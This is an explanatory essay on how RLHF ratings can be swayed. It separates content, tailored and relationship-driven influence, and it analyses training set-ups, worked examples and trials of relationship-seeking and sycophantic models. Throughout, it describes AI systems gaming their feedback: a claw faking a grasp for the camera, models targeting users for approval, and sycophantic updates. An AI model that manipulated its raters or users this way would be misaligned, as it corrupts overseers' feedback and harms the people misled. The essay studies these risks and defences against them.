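# What separating raters from users protects against: influence through a relationship and influence through a single transcript

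## How AI outputs are rated, and the ways a rating can be influenced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then adjusts the first model so that its replies score well with the second model. Developers of chat assistants now add other kinds of training data, including synthetic text generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but human feedback "continues to play a central role", according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Developers also use ratings to test finished models and to decide which version to release.

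A *judge* is anyone whose rating of an AI output is used in training or testing, whether or not they took part in the conversation. A *user* is a person who talks to the model for their own purposes. A developer can let users act as judges or give the transcript to a *separate rater*, a judge who took no part in the conversation. Using a separate rater is meant to keep the model from winning over its judge, since the two have never talked. How much protection this gives depends on how the model would have won the judge over.

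### From a comparison to a reward

The standard reference for the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For each prompt, usually one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's test interface, the model wrote between four and nine replies, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, so the team got a lot of data from each ranking. It hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts.

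Those comparisons trained a *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. Training fits the numbers to this rule:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the judge is equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the judge picks A is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The loss on a single comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is large when the reward model has scored the losing reply well above the winning one.

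No person takes part in the last stage. The model gets a prompt, writes one reply, receives the reward model's score, and the episode ends. A reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards replies that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. So whatever swayed the contractors when they ranked replies is now part of the reward model, and training applies it to prompts that no contractor ever saw. If contractors favour confident answers to questions they can't check, the reward model scores confident replies higher, and the model being trained learns to sound more confident.

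### Who gives the rating

The InstructGPT contractors were separate raters who read prompts other people had written, inferred as best they could what those people wanted, and skipped the prompts where they couldn't tell. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so a labeler might reward an answer to a question the user had not meant to ask.

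*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a different set-up at Anthropic, in which paid workers held the conversation themselves. A worker typed a request, the model returned two replies, the worker chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there, typically for about four comparisons. The worker was therefore both the model's conversation partner and its judge, though not a user, since the conversation was the job. Roughly 20 prolific workers had supplied about 80% of the data when Anthropic reviewed them, and it kept a selected list of workers on throughout the project. In the final phase, it retrained the models about once a week for five weeks and put each new version in front of the workers. Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect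 them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

Users can also rate outputs. *User feedback* includes both the buttons they press and their other behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on heart-emoji reactions and lists other possible signals: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. A user who comes back gives a rating without being asked and without knowing it. User feedback is attractive partly because it is free, whereas contractors charge.

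Some products use all of these judges together. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators received a complete conversation history and judged only the final reply, while others chatted with the character in real time and judged it turn by turn. Separate models, trained on live traffic, predicted whether a user would press thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Meta did not use the thumbs-up predictor directly in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to press thumbs up as a conversation ends, when flattery and goodbyes are common, so a high score may reflect the farewell more than the help. It used the predictor only as one of the scores for selecting good candidate replies to train on.

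According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users when they needed correction or a caveat. OpenAI thinks these ratings contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes it made at the same time. User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company started withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

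### The worry about approval

Researchers identified the general problem well before chat assistants were widely used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a human in the reward loop may give an agent "incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the term *feedback tampering* for cases where an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to systems whose only action is to produce text. Such a system could manipulate a person into giving it better feedback, which particularly worried them because language is good at swaying human judgement. They suggested a possible remedy, "using a separate human to evaluate the behaviour" rather than the person who interacts with the system.

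*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that a system can learn to tamper with its users if shifting their interests could raise its expected reward. Being able to learn tampering is necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. The concern also applies to systems with no intent to manipulate, because training reinforces whichever replies pleased the rater, including any that pleased for bad reasons.

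### Three routes to a higher rating

Suppose a salaried employee asks an AI assistant whether she can deduct the cost of her home office from her taxes. Only self-employed people can do this where she lives, but the assistant tells her she can, names the form and calculates her saving to the nearest ten dollars, all without hedging.

Imagine three people rating that confident, wrong answer: a user who has talked with the assistant almost daily for six months, a new user who asked the same question an hour after signing up, and a stranger paid to rate the answer from the transcript alone. None of them knows the rule. What could lead each of them to rate it too highly?

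The stranger can judge only what is on the page. The answer is fluent and specific, and its form number looks as if somebody checked it. These features influence the two users as well. *Content-mediated influence* means raising any reader's rating through what is in the transcript, without earlier contact. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts a clear example in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. Anyone watching through that camera would have seen the same thing. Bai and colleagues report a text example similar to the tax answer. Their reward model strongly preferred a polished, subtly wrong explanation of United States presidential elections to a reply that admitted ignorance. They suspect this happened partly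 because people had written both replies, while the reward model had trained only on text from models. The example therefore shows that such a failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

The six-month user's rating also depends on her history with the assistant. She may like the assistant by now and feel that a thumbs down would be rude. She may have stopped looking things up for herself, so she has nothing to compare the answer with. Or half a year of cheerful yeses may have taught her to see a plain yes as good service and "ask an accountant" as a dodge. This is *relationship-mediated influence*, which raises a judge's later ratings by changing the judge over repeated contact, through rapport, dependence or altered preferences. Without those six months, she would rate the same answer lower. Earlier replies change her judgment but a later reply receives the higher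 rating, which matters a good deal for whether training can reward this kind of influence.

The new user's rating can be influenced in a way that fits neither kind. Suppose she mentioned in her question that she has always done her own taxes and never needed an accountant. The reply opens by telling her that people who do their own returns spot things accountants miss, and that she has just spotted one. She is pleased and gives it a thumbs up. This is her first conversation, so the influence didn't come from a relationship. But the compliment wouldn't work on just any reader either. The stranger sees praise meant for someone else and is unmoved, or finds it off-putting.

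*Tailored influence* is raising a rating by fitting the reply to what the model knows or infers about a particular judge, and it can happen in a single message. It needs its own name because confusing it with a relationship effect or a content effect leads to bad decisions. A developer who mistakes it for a relationship effect will expect to stop it by never letting the same judge meet the model twice, but one message is enough. If the developer instead mistakes it for a content effect, they will conclude that a separate rater won't help, even though a reply tailored to someone else doesn't sway that rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that, with simulated users, a model could learn from cues in the conversation which users to target, which is a reason to take tailored influence seriously.

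Stored memory makes tailored influence easy to confuse with influence through a relationship. After six months, an assistant may have notes on a user's job, her worries and her dislike of caveats, and a reply that draws on them can fit her very closely. This is still tailored influence, because the notes change the information the model has to work with, not the user herself. If the developer deleted the notes, the tailoring would stop, but she would still be fond of the assistant and in the habit of not checking its replies.

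To distinguish the three, we can write R(j, h, t) for the rating that judge j, with a history h of contact with the model, gives to transcript t.

- Content-mediated influence is a change to t that raises R for judges in general, even when h is empty.
- Tailored influence is a change to t that raises R for this j and does little or nothing for the average judge.
- Relationship-mediated influence raises R through h, with j and t held fixed.

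All three kinds of influence can contribute to one high rating, and they probably would contribute to the six-month user's rating. Sycophancy doesn't correspond to just one kind, because the word describes what a reply does rather than why its rating rose. A stock "great question" may please nearly everybody, while agreeing with one person's pet theory pleases that person.

The phrase "judges in general" also has to be read loosely, because any pool of judges has its own tastes. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labelers, accuracy was 72.4% for those labelers and 69.6% for the rest. Most of what the reward models had learned applied to new people, but a little was specific to the original group. A model can fit itself to forty contractors much as it can to one taxpayer, and when the group is large enough, tailored influence becomes hard to distinguish from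 content-mediated influence.

### When a high rating is simply earned

Many ratings are high because the reply is good. Suppose the assistant had correctly told the user that she is an employee and explained the rule, fluently and warmly, and that she trusted it because it had been right forty times before. Trust built on a good record is evidence, and she is reasonable to use it. Sharma and colleagues make a similar allowance in their study of how assistants can disempower people. They hold that neither a change in someone's behaviour nor deference shows harm by itself. They ask whether the person ends up with distorted beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions at odds with their values.

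Kenton and colleagues offer a stricter definition. They call a system's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, such as by giving it higher reward, and does so because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, left them with a faulty mental state, or put them under pressure. The definition doesn't require intent, which is sensible because it is hard to tell whether a language model has any. The definition is broad, as they concede, and covers graphic warnings about smoking and stories with a good twist.

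For ratings, a narrower test is often enough, namely whether the rating depends on the quality the judge was supposed to assess. One can replace the wrong tax answer with the right one while keeping the tone, the compliment and the history the same. If the rating hardly changes, something other than correctness is keeping it high. Another check is whether the judge would withdraw the rating after learning more. All three readers would presumably withdraw their approval once the tax office wrote to the employee, but none would do so on learning that a correct answer had also been pleasant to read.

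The test assumes that there is an answer to check against and that the developer wanted correctness. Neither is always true. In Nie and colleagues, annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, for a product whose goal was engagement. When a user of such a product comes back every evening because she has grown fond of a character, her visits measure what the developer set out to measure. Calling that improper influence requires a standard other than the rating, such as her own view of how she wants to spend her evenings.

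## Tracing which kind of influence a training setup can reward

A developer can work out which kinds of influence a training setup is able to reward before collecting a single rating. Doing so takes three facts about the setup:

- who gives the rating;
- what passed between that judge and the model beforehand, meaning both what the judge has read and what the model has learned about the judge;
- which of the model's outputs receive *credit* for the rating, that is, which ones training treats as having earned it and so makes more likely.

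For InstructGPT, a separate rater judged the replies, and the model had no information about that rater. In Bai and colleagues' setup at Anthropic, the workers who judged the replies were talking to the model themselves. They had read its earlier messages, it had theirs as input, and the most prolific workers had probably been talking to earlier versions of it for weeks. In both setups, credit was assigned to one reply at a time.

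### A rating depends on the judge's state

The simplest useful model has two parts. A rating depends on what is in front of the judge and on the state the judge is in:

r = f(content, judge's state)

The judge's state then changes with what she reads:

next state = g(current state, the output she has just read)

The state covers everything about the judge that affects her rating, so it replaces both the person and her history in the earlier notation R(j, h, t). Content-mediated influence raises f for nearly any state, tailored influence raises it for the state this judge is already in, and relationship-mediated influence works through g.

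*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this model. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function, but the paper uses one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. A cognitive state can include preferences, beliefs and moods, because a rating mixes all of these and existing techniques can't separate them.

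Now compare two replies the model could give at some point in a long acquaintance with a judge. The advantage of the first over the second, as far as training is concerned, is

(difference in the ratings of the replies themselves) + Σ w × (difference each makes to a later rating)

where the sum runs over later ratings and w, between 0 and 1, is the share of each later rating that training credits back to this reply. Everything that a relationship contributes is in the sum. For the sum to be above zero, three things must hold:

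- the earlier reply changed the judge who gives the later ratings;
- the developer uses those later ratings;
- credit for them reaches the earlier reply, so that w is above zero.

A separate rater has had no contact with the model, so the earlier reply did not change her and the sum is zero whatever w is. Short episodes, in which the model writes one reply and receives one score, set w to zero whoever the rater is. Training rewards influence through a relationship only when both barriers are gone, and a developer can remove one without the other. Switching from contractors' ratings to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings removes the first barrier, and training on whole months of conversation removes the second.

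The condition about using later ratings gets less attention, but it offers an easy remedy. A developer could accept thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only from people in their first week with the product. Long-standing users might still be attached, but their attachment would never affect the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 6 from any judge and doesn't affect her later ratings. The model has three alternatives. A rapport-building reply scores 5.5, because it uses space on friendliness that could have gone to the question, but it raises the same judge's next four ratings by 0.3 each. A tailored reply scores 7 from the person who asked and 5.8 from anyone else. A persuasive error scores 6.5 from any judge.

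Each cell below gives the total credited to a reply, minus what the honest reply would have earned in the same setup.

| Reply | User rates, credit per message | User rates, credit across sessions | Separate rater, credit per message | Separate rater, credit across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport-building | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tailored | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Persuasive error | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

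The +0.7 is the four later lifts (1.2 in all) minus the 0.5 the reply lost at the start. The friendly reply would still come out ahead with only two later ratings, or with about 42% of the lift from all four credited back to it. If the lift were permanent, even 0.01 per rating would outweigh the initial loss by the fifty-first later rating.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this sort. In their simplest setting, a person starts in one state and a single action can move them irreversibly into another. If the AI can earn a higher average rating per step in the new state than in the old one, then over a long enough horizon the policy with the highest total reward always moves them. In their example, a man called Bob hates conspiracy theories. He rates the first batch an AI shows him at −100, becomes a conspiracy theorist, and rates every later batch at +100. Over more than two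 steps, converting him earns a higher total rating than leaving him as he was.

Whether training rewards the tailored reply depends on who rates it, not on the length of credit, because the whole gain arrives with a single rating. Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will evaluate it, so it can learn only what works on annotators on average. They make an exception for annotators who hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's workers did, because those annotators reveal things about themselves as they type. In the example, switching from contractors to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings turns tailoring from a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 1, even if the developer keeps training one message at a time. The developer may still feel safe, because the barrier against rapport remains.

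Neither barrier protects against the persuasive error, because a reader can be won over within a single reply. Carroll and colleagues model this by treating each word-sized piece of the reply as a separate action, though they admit this stretches their framework. The judge's state changes as she reads, and she rates the whole reply from the state she is in at the end. On that reading, even an episode of one reply leaves plenty of room for influence.

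### Two cautions about short credit

The table assumes that nobody ever discovers the persuasive error, and short credit looks harmless at worst only under that assumption. Suppose the user finds out and her next four ratings fall by 0.2 each. With user ratings and credit across sessions, the error now loses 0.3 overall (0.5 − 0.8), so training discourages it. With credit per message, it still gains 0.5. A separate rater never learns about the letter from the tax office, so longer credit doesn't help when the ratings come from someone other than the user.

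Recommender systems have had this problem for years. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system optimized one step ahead will choose it, while one optimized over a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. They also point out that a horizon long enough to penalize clickbait may be long enough for the system to learn how to make users form a habit. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

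The other caution concerns influence that nobody rewarded as such. The rapport-building reply in the example scores below the honest one at first. Many friendly replies don't. If a warm reply scored 6.2 from the user on the spot, training would favour it with credit per message, and any attachment would come along as a by-product. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make the same distinction: taking away the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour. The calculation gives what training can reward through a given route. It can't guarantee that users stay unattached. (With a separate rater, the by-product would appear only if strangers also reward warmth.)

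There is little evidence yet on how strongly long credit encourages influence in language models. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users with horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and suspect that their method was too weak an optimiser. That seems a fair reading, but it means their result gives no experimental support for the +0.7 in the table.

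### Credit can reach further than the episode

A developer who trains on single replies will naturally assume that w is zero. It may not be.

Even when each episode contains only one message, the reward can depend on what happens afterward. This would be true if the developer scored each message by whether the user comes back the next day, one of the signals that *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* lists. Similarly, if the recorded score for a message were the sum of the user's current rating and her next four, the rapport-building reply would receive its +0.7 even though training is nominally per-message.

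Carroll and colleagues analyze recommender systems that pick each video by predicted watch time over the whole session, as YouTube did in 2016. Although such a system chooses one video at a time, repeated retraining can push it toward choices that increase watch time over the whole session. The developer deploys the system, records how long people watch, refits the predictor and deploys it again. Each refit estimates the long-run value of the current way of choosing videos, and the next deployment chooses better by that estimate. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this loop policy iteration, and with accurate enough estimates it converges on the policy that is best over the whole session. Real estimates are noisy and audiences change, so nobody knows how close a deployed system gets to that policy. A sound rule is to treat the longest period that any recorded metric covers as the system's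 real horizon.

Selection between versions can do the same thing, and there are experiments on this. Krueger and colleagues study what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner's own behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn the behaviour at above-chance rates even with unlimited training. A change elsewhere in the training process can *reveal* a hidden incentive.

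Their main test for reinforcement learning has almost the same structure as the rapport-building reply. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect every time, and under ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same and each agent still learned only from its current reward, but the copying step favoured agents that were benefiting from earlier cooperation.

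Part of that result has another cause. Cooperation appeared even when copying happened after every move, so there was no period longer than one move for selection to reward. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learning loop that summed reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one move. Selection over a longer period is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but population-based training also reveals it in some other way, which has a parallel in the pooled thumbs ratings discussed below.

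A company also runs an outer loop when it chooses which version of its assistant to release. Suppose that, in the invented example, one version always gives the honest reply, and another opens with the rapport-building reply and is honest from then on. Over five messages, users give the honest version an average rating of 6.00. The other version averages (5.5 + 4 × 6.3) / 5 = 6.14 and would be chosen, although neither was trained across messages. OpenAI made this general type of choice when it released the April 2025 update partly because trial users liked it. How much attachment could affect such a trial depends on the trial's length, and a few days would leave users little time to become attached.

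In the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, short episodes with user ratings hide the incentive to build rapport, since attached users would still raise the average rating. Using a separate rater removes the incentive, because the user's attachment doesn't affect the rater's score. This is a good reason to trust separation more than short episodes, since someone on another team can reveal a hidden incentive by adding a retention metric or a longer trial, without touching the training code.

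The same paper tests a remedy that resembles separation. *Context swapping* rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the simple tests, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen in ordinary training, though with ten learners and copying after every move, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, showing an article to a type of reader raised that type's interest in the topic, and population-based training made readers' interests drift faster and further. Swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method was a poor fit because the best recommendations differ between copies once the copies have diverged.

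That failure is limited evidence about separate raters, because under context swapping the altered readers still supply the feedback and only the learner that benefits changes, whereas a separate rater was never altered. Swapping would also achieve little for a chat assistant whose copies all share the same weights, because the same model gets the credit whichever copy the user meets next. The simple tests, the recommender and the examples in Carroll and colleagues are all toy simulations, so they show that these routes exist but not how much they matter with real people. Everitt and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues, have proposed formal training methods that block the incentive to influence the source of feedback.

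### Comparisons cancel a general lift

So far, every rating has been a number that training adds up. But much human feedback is a choice between two replies, which changes what a relationship can contribute. The following argument is based on the formula for reward models, and no experiment cited here tests it.

Suppose attachment adds the same amount c to every rating a user gives. When she compares replies A and B, the predicted chance that she picks A becomes

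σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

and c has vanished. A user who adores the assistant and a user who tolerates it will make the same choices, provided that they differ only in general goodwill. Only changed preferences between replies survive the subtraction. The employee who has learned over six months to see "ask an accountant" as a dodge will now choose the confident yes where she once chose the careful answer. So will a user who has stopped checking facts and can no longer tell which of two answers is wrong. Fondness matters too if it lifts affectionate replies more than plain ones.

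An example in Carroll and colleagues shows how sums and comparisons can favour different behaviour. A person in their original state values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence moves them into a state where everything feels better, and they value the same two options at 25 and 20. In both states they would rather be left alone, by the same margin of 5. Over five steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 25, while influencing them four times and then stopping gives 85. An AI that maximises the sum will therefore influence a person who never wants it to. If the AI were instead trained on the person's choices between the two options, every choice would favour leaving them alone.

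This protection applies only when one judge compares two replies at the same moment, as Anthropic's workers did. It doesn't apply to a trial that gives version A to one group of users for a month and version B to another, because each group's goodwill counts toward the score of the version it used. It also doesn't cover most of the feedback that companies get for free because, as Williams and colleagues note, a thumbs up or down usually rates a single reply without comparing it to another.

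### Pooled thumbs can reward affection by correlation

Thumbs ratings on single replies have a further weakness, which doesn't depend on credit reaching earlier replies. This too is an argument about what could happen, not a report of something researchers have observed in a chat product.

Suppose half of all rated replies go to attached users, who press thumbs up 80% of the time regardless of the reply, and the other half go to everyone else, who do so 50% of the time. Attached users write affectionately and tend to get affection back, so 60% of the replies they receive are affectionate, against 10% for other users. Affection has no effect on anybody's rating. When all the ratings are pooled, affectionate replies still have an approval rate of about 76% and plain replies about 59%, because most of the affectionate ones went to attached users, who approve more often. A reward model trained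 only on the replies and their ratings would score affection higher. Training would then make the assistant more affectionate with everyone, including new users who might become attached as a result.

Assigning credit to each message separately does not prevent training from rewarding influence through a relationship. The relationship has already changed the user by the time she rates the current reply, so that reply gets a higher rating even if no credit goes back to earlier messages.

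Krueger and colleagues saw a learner make a similar mistake in their prisoner's dilemma. They used Q-learning, which here kept a running average of the reward that followed each action, and again set it to ignore future rewards. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round. But an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its average for cooperation comes mostly from rounds in which the previous move had already earned it a point. Its average for defection comes mostly from rounds without that point. In 10 of 30 runs, the two averages stayed close and the agent kept cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to give the agent an artificial memory of a bad round of defection and fix its starting state. Without such help, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can occur, but gives no reason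 to think it is common.

There are fairly simple corrections for pooled thumbs. A reward model that reads the whole conversation may identify an attached user from her messages and learn to predict a thumbs up from her for any reply, so that affectionate replies get no extra reward. This won't work for attachment that doesn't show in the text. The developer can also subtract each user's average from her ratings. In the example, this takes 80 points from one group and 50 from the other, which removes the apparent advantage of affectionate replies.

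## Checking whether a relationship raises ratings over time

In the worked example, the rapport-building reply was worthwhile because it raised the same judge's next four ratings by 0.3 each, a number made up for the example. Experiments can test whether real people rate a model higher as they get to know it, and most of the relevant trials date from 2025 and 2026.

### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

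Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

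The researchers used a *steering vector* to control how hard the model tried to befriend people. This is a fixed pattern that they multiplied by a number, λ, and added to the model's internal activations while it wrote. At λ = +1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it were invested in the person. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each participant had the same level (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. An instruction to be friendly would have been less reliable, because participants can override it by asking the model to act differently. In simulations where users asked for a different manner halfway through, models following such instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely changed.

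Participants were also randomly assigned a topic, either personal matters or UK policy, and a model with or without notes on their earlier conversations. After every conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. The relationship-seeking versions showed no advantage in helpfulness at any stage. The difference in helpfulness averaged 0.2 points over the month, with a confidence interval from about −1.9 to 2.3.

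So the later lift in the worked example had the wrong sign, at least for this model and this question. Over the weeks, participants warmed only to the kind of model whose behavior wasn't aimed at winning them over.

The gap may also have narrowed because participants' expectations changed. Each participant met only one version, and people may rate a model against what they have come to expect from it. After twenty sessions with a chatty model, participants may have come to see chattiness as normal, but they might still have picked a chatty reply over a formal one if offered both side by side. Nobody in the trial made that comparison at the end of the month. The reason for the narrowing hardly matters to a developer who trains on single scores, since the score falls either way, but it could matter a lot to one who trains on comparisons.

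Kirk and colleagues plotted each outcome against λ and found that engagingness peaked at a moderate λ of 0.5, then fell as λ approached 1. They also had another language model score 100 systems released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 system scored about λ = 0.28. A developer who starts there and trains on first impressions of how engaging a reply is would therefore tend to make the model friendlier, until λ reached about 0.5.

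Giving the model notes on earlier conversations had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings, even though participants noticed a difference. When asked whether the model seemed to remember them, they averaged 84 out of 100 with notes and 33 without. This is mildly reassuring about models using stored memory to tailor their influence. But nobody had trained this model to use its notes to earn higher ratings, so we can't infer from this result how well a model trained that way would do.

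### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can keep playing after the games have stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the engagingness and likeability ratings. They measured wanting mainly through *separation distress*. Each Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

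Relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress by 6 points on average. Separation distress grew in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster the more relationship-seeking the model was. After the month, people who had talked with a relationship-seeking version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The single-session group showed no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

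The evidence that wanting grew steadily is weaker than those averages suggest. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so some of the rise may be a reaction to the ending. As a measure that didn't depend on self-report, the researchers let participants choose on the last day between leaving at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, but participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. Within the month-long study, participants who used relationship-seeking versions of the model were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those who used relationship-avoiding ones.

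For 23% of participants, liking trended down while wanting trended up. The researchers estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose ratings barely moved counts the same as one whose ratings moved a lot. Each wanting trend is also based on just four weekly answers.

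A month with a relationship-seeking version also made participants about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, but a single session did not. Kirk and colleagues ran weekly persuasion tasks on moral dilemmas and on donating part of a bonus to charity, but are reporting those results separately.

### A fresh judge gives the first-session verdict

A separate rater has no history with the model, so she is in much the same position as a participant in session one, when relationship-seeking appeals most. Based on the numbers from Kirk and colleagues, a developer who asked new raters how engaging each version was would find an 11-point advantage for the relationship-seeking one, while people who had used the model for a month would report a 4-point advantage.

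Separating raters from users can't correct this error, because it removes the judge's history with the model, which would have corrected it. An earlier suggestion, to accept thumbs ratings only from people in their first week with a product, has the same defect because it keeps boredom out of the training data along with attachment.

The comparison is imperfect because the participants in session one had just had the conversation themselves, whereas a separate rater reads somebody else's. Jokes and expressions of concern aimed at another person may charm her less, in which case 11 points is too high for her. But the error should still be in the same direction if they charm her at all.

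Changing what raters are asked might help more than changing who the raters are. Relationship-seeking did not raise helpfulness ratings in the first session or the twentieth, so a developer who asks about helpfulness seems to avoid the problem. It is less clear whether this holds outside this trial.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) got different results with a different kind of pleasing behaviour. Their main study assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, so that agreement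 could do harm.

Participants consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, and this advantage did not fade over time, unlike engagingness in the UK trial. They also felt more understood by the sycophantic version. That feeling grew over the three weeks with both versions, but only a little with the neutral one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, the sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with the more relationship-seeking versions.

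What people talked about may explain more of the difference than the fact that one team tested warmth and the other tested agreement, because steering Llama towards relationship-seeking also made it much more sycophantic. Someone who brings a personal dilemma may count support as help, while someone debating UK policy probably doesn't. A smaller study in the same paper fits this explanation. After one conversation about a personal situation, 391 participants rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (by 0.73), but there was no significant difference for practical advice and new perspectives. A judge who calls a response "helpful" could mean either kind of benefit.

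Participants' growing sense of being understood is the closest thing in these trials to a relationship that raises ratings. The system kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have come from the participants rather than from replies tailored to them over time. They may have become more attached, or they may have learned to describe their problems in ways that got better answers, which would be a good reason for a higher rating. The increases were small, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

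Repeated use also affected how participants saw other people. Those with the sycophantic version saw a smaller gap between the AI and their friends and family as sources of advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, than the neutral group did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. In a single-conversation study with 592 participants, those who had just talked with the sycophantic version expected to need more effort, by 0.18 standard deviations, to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. These effects are small, and a rating of the reply would not capture them, whether it came from the user or a separate rater.

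### Other trials of trust and dependence

Earlier research also found that a chatbot can become less appealing with repeated contact. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. As time went on, they found it less socially attractive and told it less about themselves.

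A 2026 trial, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, points the other way. It followed people who used a chatbot as an exercise coach for six weeks. Participants trusted the empathetic version more, and perceptions of the chatbot improved modestly with repeated use, though empathy did not consistently account for the improvement. But 18 participants did not complete the six weeks. When people who dislike a chatbot leave, the average rating goes up even if nobody has changed their mind. The same thing happens in any product, so a developer who sees higher ratings from long-standing users should first check how those users rated the model when they were new.

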